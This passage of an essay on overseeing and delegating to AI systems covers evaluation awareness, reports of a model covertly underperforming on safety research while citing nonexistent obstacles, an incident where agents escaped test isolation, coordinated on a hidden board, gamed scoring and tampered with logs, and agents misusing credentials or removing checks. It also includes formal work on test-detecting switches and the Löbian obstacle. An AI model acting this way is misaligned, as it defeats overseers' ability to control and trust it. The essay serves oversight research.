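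It is harder to find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Anthropic investigates this by examining its models' internal workings during safety audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's process linked Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to one of its choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results without that information.

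In one small experiment, a model cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

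Fable 5.2 had seemed almost perfectly honest in most of peralice's other tests, and peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved this kind of cheating. But some of what looked like grading errors turned out to be real cheating, in which the model had misdescribed its own code. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. Its low cheating rate on traps was therefore a poor predictor of its honesty elsewhere. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

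OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models' behaviour in real situations with their performance in a similar safety test of whether agents respect warnings they come across while working. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

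This seems to have happened because many models misidentified what was being tested. Some interpreted the warning as a prompt injection, text planted to trick a model into following someone else's instructions. Ignoring a warning is the right response if it is a trick. Infobae reports that the models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified the purpose of the test and 22.8% where they identified it as a test about prompt injection.

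Hsu and Arnesen also tested the two factors separately. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* similarly found that one Qwen3 model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the situation as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated it as a test of its boundaries.

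So an overseer can't just lower a model's score a little on the assumption that it behaves better when it recognises a test. She would have to know what the model thinks she is looking for. Test scores still contain some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore a reasonable guide to which models would ignore warnings more often, although it was a poor guide to how often they would do so.

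Some of what looks like skill at spotting tests may be general suspicion. peralice's post was originally called "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice is no longer sure that this is true. A model that suspects a test everywhere should behave much the same in tests and in real use, so its test results would predict its real behaviour well. Hsu and Arnesen's models described 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases as tests, compared with 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, so they distinguished the two to a large extent. A participant in an online discussion of OpenAI's simulation method suggests that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files can trigger suspicion during real work.

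More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that an environment that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next. Overseers have to keep making tests more realistic because models keep getting better at detecting their flaws.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search that text for signs of trouble. This helps an overseer predict what a model will do, because she can read its plan before the model carries it out. The method works only if the important decisions appear in the text.

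Monitoring sometimes misses bad behaviour in today's AI systems. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI report about its model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on AI safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitoring systems didn't flag the behaviour.

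OpenAI then gave Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, didn't show this pattern.

Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. He thinks a simpler explanation is that it finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. That would be less sinister than a plan to sabotage safety research, but someone reading Astra's reasoning could still expect an honest effort and not get one.

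The case also shows that such behaviour can be caught by comparing results on matched tasks. OpenAI could measure the gap this way without finding the decision in the reasoning, but researchers had first noticed something odd and knew what to compare. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a related worry from Anthropic's 2026 risk report, that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that people release it or watch it less closely. There may be no matched task that shows what such a model can really do.

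### The Hugging Face incident

An overseer who can't predict an agent may still be able to contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with controls designed to isolate them from the internet. The models got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

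Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, though OpenAI had put each in a separate environment. Summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

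The agents worked for days towards a single result that nobody at OpenAI wanted, which doesn't look much like an industrial accident. Their behaviour fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues allow for, in which a system is rewarded for the wrong thing. A high score on a hacking test was supposed to measure skill, but the agents could also pursue the score itself.

OpenAI was slow to notice. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen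 credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Nobody had foreseen the message board or the particular route into Hugging Face, but there was evidence weeks in advance that these agents would break out again if left alone. That cruder forecast would have been enough to justify stopping the tests, so the incident doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that people can't predict such systems. OpenAI had a working off switch but lacked the information, or the attention, to use it in time, which is the kind of failure Wiener warned about in 1960 and called ataxia.

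OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards on the company's released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a better control and wasn't using it where it was most needed. But OpenAI is judging its own safeguards after learning what the attack looked like, and the agents might have behaved differently under closer monitoring.

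The more worrying lesson is that the isolation failed even though these agents were not superintelligent and their overseers included some of the world's leading experts on AI. The overseers also found out late, and more capable agents might leave fewer traces. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a "major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one people get.

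OpenAI has also reported less dramatic failures. According to Infobae, its automated audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, or made up records without telling the user. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. An overseer who knew the agent was trying to follow the instruction could still have failed to predict this.

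After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company and changed how it was monitored. OpenAI now asks "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, so a monitor that tries to forecast the result can catch harm that a list of forbidden actions would miss.

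### Giving the stronger player a handicap

Isolation is a handicap meant to offset an agent's greater capability by limiting what it has to work with. Chess players have measured how well this kind of handicap works by having a strong engine start the game without some of its pieces.

In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the strongest engines of the time, which started each game without a knight. He lost the first and won the other five. Versions of Leela Chess Zero that specialise in such games have since done far better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that they had played more than a million games against people on the chess site Lichess by December 2025.

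| Leela starts without | Result |
|---|---|
| A knight | Won 24, lost 5 and drew 2 against grandmasters rated around 2500 |
| A rook | Beats grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games |
| Its queen | Roughly even in very fast games against players close to international master level, one rank below grandmaster |

So extra material can make up for weaker play, but it takes a lot. Most club players would still lose to Leela if it played without its queen, by far the most valuable piece. Giving the human more time to think should also help. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize challenge in which Leela gave up its queen, the human gave up a knight, and players began with at most three minutes each for the whole game.

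People found it hard to forecast how large a handicap would be enough to offset the engine's advantage. When Leela's developers introduced the version that plays without a rook, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its strength at between 2300 and 2500, at or below the usual grandmaster level. After later improvements, it was beating grandmasters. The Leela team doubts that anyone had imagined this when the project began two years earlier.

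Much of the improvement came from modelling the opponent. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is a rook down it rates every move as losing and passes up risky attacks that a human would probably mishandle. Leela's specialised versions learned to play against opponents who make the same kinds of mistakes as strong humans. A handicap that is large enough today may therefore become too small if the agent learns more about its overseer, even if it gets no better at anything else.

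The chess results refute the idea that the smarter side always wins. Even the strongest engine couldn't beat a competent player if it started with only its king. Similarly, a superintelligence that couldn't affect anything outside its computer could neither harm nor help anyone.

But handicaps are less reliable for AI systems than they are in chess. A chess engine that starts without its queen can't put it back on the board, whereas OpenAI's agents gave themselves the internet access that the test was supposed to deny them. Chess players also know what each piece is worth, and they can adjust the odds after every defeat because losing a game does them almost no harm. Nobody knows how much an internet connection would help a superintelligence, or how many attempts people would get to find out.

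## When is it reasonable to delegate to a system one cannot predict?

Anyone who uses a capable machine she can't fully contain relies on it to some extent, much as a patient relies on a surgeon. A patient under anaesthetic can't predict where the surgeon will cut, and she couldn't tell a good cut from a bad one even if she were awake. According to premise 4, she has no good grounds for trusting him unless she can predict or control him. Most people think she often does have good grounds, and philosophers and economists have tried to work out what they are.

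### Relying on people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believes without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could gather the evidence for some of these beliefs himself. But he couldn't do so for all of them, because the world is too large and one person's time and intellect are too limited, as Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Hardwig concludes that depending on experts can be rational. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes a way such beliefs could be justified and count as knowledge.

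Hardwig would soon find out if the mechanic was wrong about the carburettor, because the car would stall again. But he could live beside a nuclear plant for decades without finding out that the experts were wrong about nuclear power.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust*, describes trust as a belief in someone's goodwill and competence that makes people willing to give that person discretion over things they care about, and so to accept being vulnerable. She distinguishes this from mere reliance because a friend we trust can betray us, while a clock we rely on can only disappoint us by stopping. She also notes that people can violate trust by doing more than their job, like a secretary who is asked to retype a manuscript and also improves its style. Such overstepping is harder to recognize when the person has been given more discretion.

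A writer in The Hedgehog Review (2001) objects that much of what Baier calls trust is really confidence in qualifications and penalties. Baier says she trusts her plumber, but she also knows that she can refuse to rehire him and warn her neighbours if he does a bad job.

Both descriptions may be true of the same plumber, but they give his customer different reasons to rely on him. The threat of losing work protects her only if someone might discover a bad job. Goodwill protects her either way, so it matters more as the work becomes harder to check.

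### Which grounds carry over to a machine?

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of bias, and track records.

Track records seem to carry over best from human experts to machines. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether the sky goes dark at the predicted time, and the same check works if a machine did the calculation.

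Agreement among experts is harder to rely on, because it adds little evidence if their opinions aren't independent. If ten followers repeat whatever their guru believes, a novice has only the guru's word. Similarly, a thousand copies of one AI model provide little more evidence than a single copy, and models from different companies may share mistakes if they learned from the same texts.

Credentials work poorly as a reason to trust a system far more capable than people. Surgeons can examine other surgeons, but perhaps only other superintelligences could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, and people would then need some reason to trust those examiners.

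Economists study penalties and incentives in principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a customer, delegates a job to an agent, such as a plumber, who knows more about it and may want something different. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the principal's main tools as specifying what the agent may do, requiring reports, and imposing constraints that let her detect and correct deviations. She can also use incentives to align the agent's interests with her own.

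Suppose a plumber could save £100 by cutting a corner, but there is a one in ten chance that the customer would find out and he would lose £5,000 of future work. Cutting the corner would then cost him £500 on average, so he has a good reason to do the job properly even if he doesn't care about the customer's pipes. But if he were skilled enough to reduce the chance of discovery to one in a thousand, the average cost would fall to £5, and the threat of losing work would no longer deter him. A machine far more capable than its overseer could probably hide bad work in the same way. Penalties also work only on an agent that wants something people can take away. The threat of being switched off would do little to deter a machine that doesn't mind it or can prevent it.

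Baum and colleagues worry that an AI agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that differ from what the principal asked for. They don't think it has rival interests that people could align through incentives. This distinction may not matter much for an agent that steadily pursues a goal it learned by mistake, since it could have as much reason as the plumber to hide what it is doing. Baum and colleagues also point out that a manager can check in conversation whether a subordinate understands why a task matters, and can rely on the subordinate's professional training to fill gaps in the instructions, but neither is reliable with an AI agent.

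Shared interests may be the hardest of these grounds to reproduce in a machine. Airline passengers can be confident that their pilot wants to land safely, because he would be in the same crash. A machine that has backup copies elsewhere isn't in the same danger. Any concern it had for the passengers would have to come from its design or training, and nobody could infer that concern from the machine's situation the way passengers can infer the pilot's motives from his.

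### Letting a better judge decide

Suppose that an expert does share someone's goals and simply knows more than she does. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out what it means to defer to such an expert. Their answer is that she should prefer to give the expert power of attorney. Whatever decision she might face, she should expect to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using her own. In symbols,

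E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O)

for every option O that she could pick herself. S is the strategy of taking whichever option the expert's probabilities recommend, and E_π is the value she expects according to her own probabilities, π.

One of their examples could describe a medical diagnosis. A patient has either illness A or illness B, and thinks each is equally likely. Her doctor is 90% confident that she has A if she does, and 80% confident that she has B if she does. The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the patient picks a treatment herself, the expected value is 0. If she lets the doctor decide, it is 1, because he always favours the illness she has. She doesn't know which treatment he will choose, but she knows enough about how his opinions relate to the truth to be sure he will choose the right one.

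In another of their examples, the expert assigns only 20% probability to whichever possibility is true. Letting such a doctor decide would be worth −1, so the patient would do better to toss a coin.

A person can defer to an expert without copying his opinions. If the first patient hears that her doctor is 90% confident of A, she should become certain of it, because he would be only 20% confident of A if she had B. It can also be reasonable to delegate to an expert who isn't perfectly calibrated. *Local Trust*, an online introduction to these ideas, describes an expert called Alice who is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something. Someone who must choose whether to delegate before hearing Alice's opinion still does at least as well in expectation by letting her decide as by deciding alone, whatever the payoffs.

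Dorst and colleagues prove that deferring in this sense is equivalent to having a high estimate of any quantity whenever the expert does:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X. For example, if someone who defers to a forecaster learns that he expects at least 20 millimetres of rain, she should expect at least 20 millimetres too. Deferring to an expert in this way is provably equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided that a wide range of measures counts as reasonable.

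People usually defer only on particular questions. Dorst and colleagues point out that someone can defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather without deferring to him about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Likewise, a mathematician could defer to a machine about which conjectures are true without letting it run her department.

These results show that someone can have good grounds for delegating a decision she can't predict. But they don't show how she could find out whether a machine's opinions are accurate enough. They also assume that the choice is guided by the expert's probabilities and that its results are judged by her own values. A machine that acts on its own goals could be right about every fact and still choose badly for her. Its accuracy would then make things worse, because it would be better at achieving those goals.

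### How sure must one be of the machine's goals?

Suppose an overseer can do a job herself and get a result worth 0.6. A machine would produce a result worth 1 if its goals fit hers, and −100 if they don't. If p is the probability that they fit, the expected value of delegating is

p − 100(1 − p).

This is more than 0.6 only if p is more than 100.6/101, or about 0.996. She should therefore do the job herself unless the risk of a bad fit is below about 0.4%.

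If the damage from a bad fit is L instead of 100, the risk must be below 0.4/(1 + L):

| Damage if the goals don't fit | Probability of fit needed | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 1 in 28 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 1 in 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.99996 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999996 | 1 in 2.5 million |

Once the damage is large, increasing it tenfold makes the acceptable risk about ten times smaller. A more capable machine may also produce larger benefits, which raise the acceptable risk. If the benefit rises from 1 to 10 while the damage rises from 100 to 1,000, the acceptable risk increases from 0.4% to 0.9%. If the damage instead rises to a million, with the same increase in benefit, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.001%.

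The acceptable risk also depends on the overseer's alternatives. If acting herself were worth −50, perhaps because she was dying of a disease that no human doctor could treat, she could reasonably accept a risk of up to about 50%. People agree to dangerous operations for this reason, but a patient whose condition is stable can wait for a safer one. A patient also mostly risks her own life, whereas someone who hands power to a superintelligence may be risking everyone's.

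Partial control also helps. In the original example, suppose a safeguard would prevent nine in ten of the disasters a badly fitting machine would cause, leaving a result worth 0 in those cases. The average damage would fall from 100 to 10, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.4% to 3.6%. An overseer can therefore combine partial control with partial trust, and more of either reduces how much she needs of the other.

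### Can a track record make one sure enough?

One way to gain confidence in a machine is to test it many times. If it fails each trial with probability q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, statisticians give 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For example, 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million.

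Even 3 million trials without a failure may not be enough for a machine that people use billions of times. The 95% confidence standard is also fairly weak, since a machine with a failure rate exactly at the bound would pass one time in 20. An overseer who wanted 99.9% confidence would need about 6.9 million trials without a failure.

Engineers use similar bounds for machines that sometimes fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies them to systems trained by reinforcement learning. In one set of tests, a system that failed in 4.12% of trials had an upper bound of 4.62% on its failure rate and passed. When the system failed in 4.51% of trials, the bound was 5.03% and it did not pass.

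All such bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million crossings in July are little evidence that a bridge is safe in ice. The bounds also assume that the machine can't distinguish a trial from real use, but current AI models often can.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows how badly this can mislead an overseer. He simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge. In real use the lava was just as dangerous, but the guardrails were there only half the time. One agent always tried to avoid the lava. The other took a safe path when it saw plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut when it didn't. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

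| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Eight failures in 100,000 trials would normally give a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on the failure rate. The second agent's failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a theorem. He assumes that the overseer sees only a finite range of behaviour, that agents can respond to signs that they are being tested, and that two possible agents behave identically in everything the overseer tests but differently elsewhere. Each test result is then as likely from one agent as from the other, so no analysis of the results can reveal which one the overseer has.

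The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and a similar problem arises when we trust people. A surgeon could treat his first thousand patients carefully while planning to harm the next, and no finite record could rule this out. Patients dismiss the possibility because of what they know about human motives, not because of his record. An overseer needs a comparable reason to think that a machine is unlikely to have hidden goals.

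In the delegation example, suppose she thinks before any tests that there is a 1% chance that the machine has bad goals but will behave well whenever it is in a test. A machine with good goals would pass every test too, so a pass doesn't help her tell them apart. The risk is still 1% after ten million passes, which is above the 0.4% limit. Now suppose she could examine the machine's internal workings in a way that catches nine in ten such machines and never raises a false alarm. If the machine passes this examination, the risk falls to about 0.1%, and delegating becomes reasonable.

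Santos-Grueiro recommends looking for internal evidence of this kind because two systems that behave identically may still do different calculations. He doesn't claim that current tools for examining AI systems can provide guarantees, and he says his theorem doesn't make tests useless or imply that a well-behaved system is deceptive.

To show that a language model can switch its behaviour like this, he trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, with about 1,500 examples. It learned to print one label when a notice announced an evaluation and another when the notice announced real use. It did this perfectly on new prompts, but when he reworded the notices, it printed the right label only 15.9% of the time and usually printed neither. The experiment shows that training can produce such a switch, but he rewarded the model for having one, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.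 An overseer could have discovered this switch by varying the wording of the notices.

A more capable system might respond to subtler signs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a hidden switch activated by features that are rare in tests but common in use. If one test input in a million activates the switch, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) adds that observing behaviour alone can't rule out such switches if the system can detect any difference between tests and real use.

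Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and use, and I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which setting it is in. If they reveal nothing, these probabilities can't differ. If I is 0.005, the probability of a harmful action can be up to 0.1 higher in use than in tests. More realistic tests help by reducing I, but very small differences are hard to guarantee. To be sure that the difference is at most one in a million, an overseer would have to reduce I to 5 × 10⁻¹³. She would also need to measure I, and her measurement would have to account for any signs that the agent could notice and she could not.

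### Setting the agenda in advance

An overseer who can't get enough evidence about an agent can still limit what she delegates to it. Baum and colleagues argue that people should exercise much of their oversight before an agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent would save her little time if she approved each reply, but if she only occasionally reviewed overall patterns, she could miss serious mistakes until it was too late.

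They propose that she first write an agenda for the agent. The agenda states the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values the agent should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. For example, it might let the agent decline invitations from strangers but require it to ask before sending anyone an unpublished manuscript. Training, built-in restrictions and outside barriers such as sandboxes then have to make the agent follow the agenda.

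Afterwards she reads what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose each of the agent's refusals last week was reasonable on its own, but most of the requests it declined came from students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She realises that she cares about mentoring and never wrote this down, so she adds it. She didn't have to predict any particular decision, and she can correct a pattern that no single decision would have revealed.

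Baum and colleagues hold the leader answerable for harm within her role even if she did everything properly and couldn't have foreseen it. A student who lost supervision is entitled to an explanation. The leader is not necessarily to blame, because she may be able to justify or excuse what happened. If the agent ignored a reasonable agenda, the company that supplied it is answerable too.

One objection they discuss is that written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They reply that their account makes empty rituals easier to recognise, because it requires an agenda that gives reasons and an inspector who looks for patterns across many actions. But they concede that this doesn't prevent the illusion.

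Another objection is that the leader may just be unlucky, because nobody can write an agenda that covers every case. The paper replies that she owes an explanation even if she was unlucky, but can escape blame if she couldn't reasonably have known about the gap. It also acknowledges that inspection takes time and attention, which employers and regulators would have to provide, and that the people affected need the standing and resources to complain.

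It is also unclear whether present agents can meet the requirements that Baum and colleagues set. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some of the agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. Baum and colleagues say that if a high-risk agent can't meet the requirements, people should postpone using it.

This reply has large consequences for delegating to a superintelligence. Baum and colleagues require records that the overseer can read and understand, but if the system is far more capable than she is, even honest records could be too difficult for her. The method also improves by learning from mistakes. The research leader can apologise to her student and change the agenda, but an overseer can't revise anything after an irreversible disaster. She could begin with tasks where mistakes do little harm and gradually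 give the agent more authority, but an agent like the one in the grid would behave well at every stage until it saw that the guardrails were gone.

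## Can a reasoner prove that a more capable system is trustworthy?

Tests can't distinguish a careful agent from one that is careful only when it sees guardrails. A proof about how the agent makes decisions might, because it would also cover untested situations. Most research on such proofs concerns machines that design other machines, but a human overseer has much the same problem.

### Approving a design without knowing its moves

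Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in complicated domains, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Whoever approves a more capable successor must therefore approve it without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. In its example, engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a machine running an entire war would need to come up with strategies the engineers hadn't thought of.

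A reasoner who can't predict what a more capable system will do could still prove something about all its actions at once. Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam, and its motors move a gate only when its program has produced a valid proof that the movement will flood nobody. An engineer who inspects the design can be sure that the machine follows this rule without knowing which gate it will open. She then has good reason to trust the machine, provided that whatever it proves is true.

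### The Löbian obstacle

That proviso causes trouble when the inspector is a machine of the same kind. Suppose the dam's old controller is deciding whether to hand over to a new, faster one. Both act only on proofs in the same theory, T, which might consist of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and a description of the dam. The old controller needs to reason like this:

1. The new controller will make a movement only if T proves that it is safe.
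2. If T proves that a movement is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every movement the new controller makes will be safe.

Step 1 comes from inspecting the design. The old controller can't prove step 2 in T, even though step 2 seems obvious to anyone who accepts T and the controller has always acted on proofs in T. By a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can establish that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove the statement. The old controller could therefore vouch only for movements that T already proves safe, and it would have to find those proofs one by one.

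Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent will approve a successor like itself, which will approve another, as identical tiles cover a floor.

Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence. For any φ, a logician can construct a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

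1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because T can check a finite proof. Combining this with L gives φ, so T proves φ.
2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. By the supposition, T can go from "T proves φ" to φ. So T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves that it proves L. Together with step 3, this gives φ.

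The argument works for any φ, such as "opening every gate at midnight will flood nobody". A controller whose theory included step 2 of its reasoning for all movements could prove that this movement was safe, and might open the gates. If φ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The obstacle depends on which theory each machine uses, not on how fast or clever the machine is. It would be the same if the new controller were an exact copy of the old one, or slower. An engineer who accepts ordinary set theory can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true, so she can trust a machine's proofs in Peano arithmetic even if it finds them a million times faster than she could. She has to accept set theory without a proof that it is sound, as people do with many other things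 they believe.

### Ways round the obstacle

A machine can also approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be the theory T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, until the last one uses T and can't approve anything as strong as itself. Starting with a stronger theory doesn't help much. An agent that accepted every theory in the series could approve a successor that used any one of them, but it would have to choose one, perhaps T₁₀₀₀, and each later successor would again need a weaker theory than the one before.

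Each step down also loses some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of each particular height, but proving it for all heights at once takes a stronger theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus the principle that its proofs are right.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless chain of agents that are all at least as strong as T. Agent n trusts the next agent only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each agent can check this for its own number, but none can prove it for every number, which prevents the chain from turning into self-trust. However, the agents can prove that the condition fails for some number, so they conclude that set theory is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent, so this is an awkward belief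 for a machine that is supposed to reason reliably.

Another of their constructions uses a number, k, that falls by one at each handover. An agent trusts its successor's proofs if k is above zero. People outside the system can make k as large as they like, but the agents never know how large it is. It is hard to say what k would correspond to in a real machine. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related technique in HOL4, a program for checking proofs. Their version relies on a large-cardinal assumption, namely that there is an infinite set so large that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists.

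Some logicians change the logic instead. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds a notion of being "assertible" to arithmetic, without assuming that every statement either is or isn't assertible. An agent can then affirm that its own reasoning is sound, but only in the sense that its conclusions are assertible, which is weaker than proving them true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something, and for which Löb's theorem can't be derived. This may be a realistic picture of people, but it doesn't help the dam's controllers, because a finite proof can always be checked in arithmetic, and Löb's argument requires little more than that.

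A less demanding solution is to check proofs one at a time. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) discusses explicit reflection, the fact that for any particular number m and statement φ, arithmetic proves "if m encodes a proof of φ, then φ". The old controller can't approve all the new one's proofs in advance, but it can check each proof as it arrives and still benefit from the new controller's speed at finding them. However, the old controller would have to keep running indefinitely and check proofs quickly enough for the gates to open on time.

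*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that the problem is an illusion. An agent that acts on proofs in T must already believe that T is sound, even though T can't prove it, so it should also trust other agents' proofs in T. This seems right for a single handover. But when the new controller approves a third, it will also rely on the belief that T is sound, so the old controller needs a reason to trust a decision that isn't based only on proofs in T. The old controller could adopt a further belief that reasoning from the first belief is sound, but adding that belief only produces the next theory in the series.

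### Trusting by degrees

The obstacle looks different for agents that use probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein warned that many similar obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. These claims are compatible, because self-reference can cause problems without Löb's theorem.

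A system that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign one to the sentence "This system gives this sentence a probability below ½." If it gives the sentence a probability below ½, it knows that the sentence is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives the sentence ½ or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0.

Paul Christiano's solution, which Yudkowsky introduced in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, lets a system know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. The system can then give the sentence a probability of exactly ½ while remaining unsure whether that probability is slightly below ½. It loses very little self-knowledge, but Demski and colleagues point out that such a system isn't computationally feasible.

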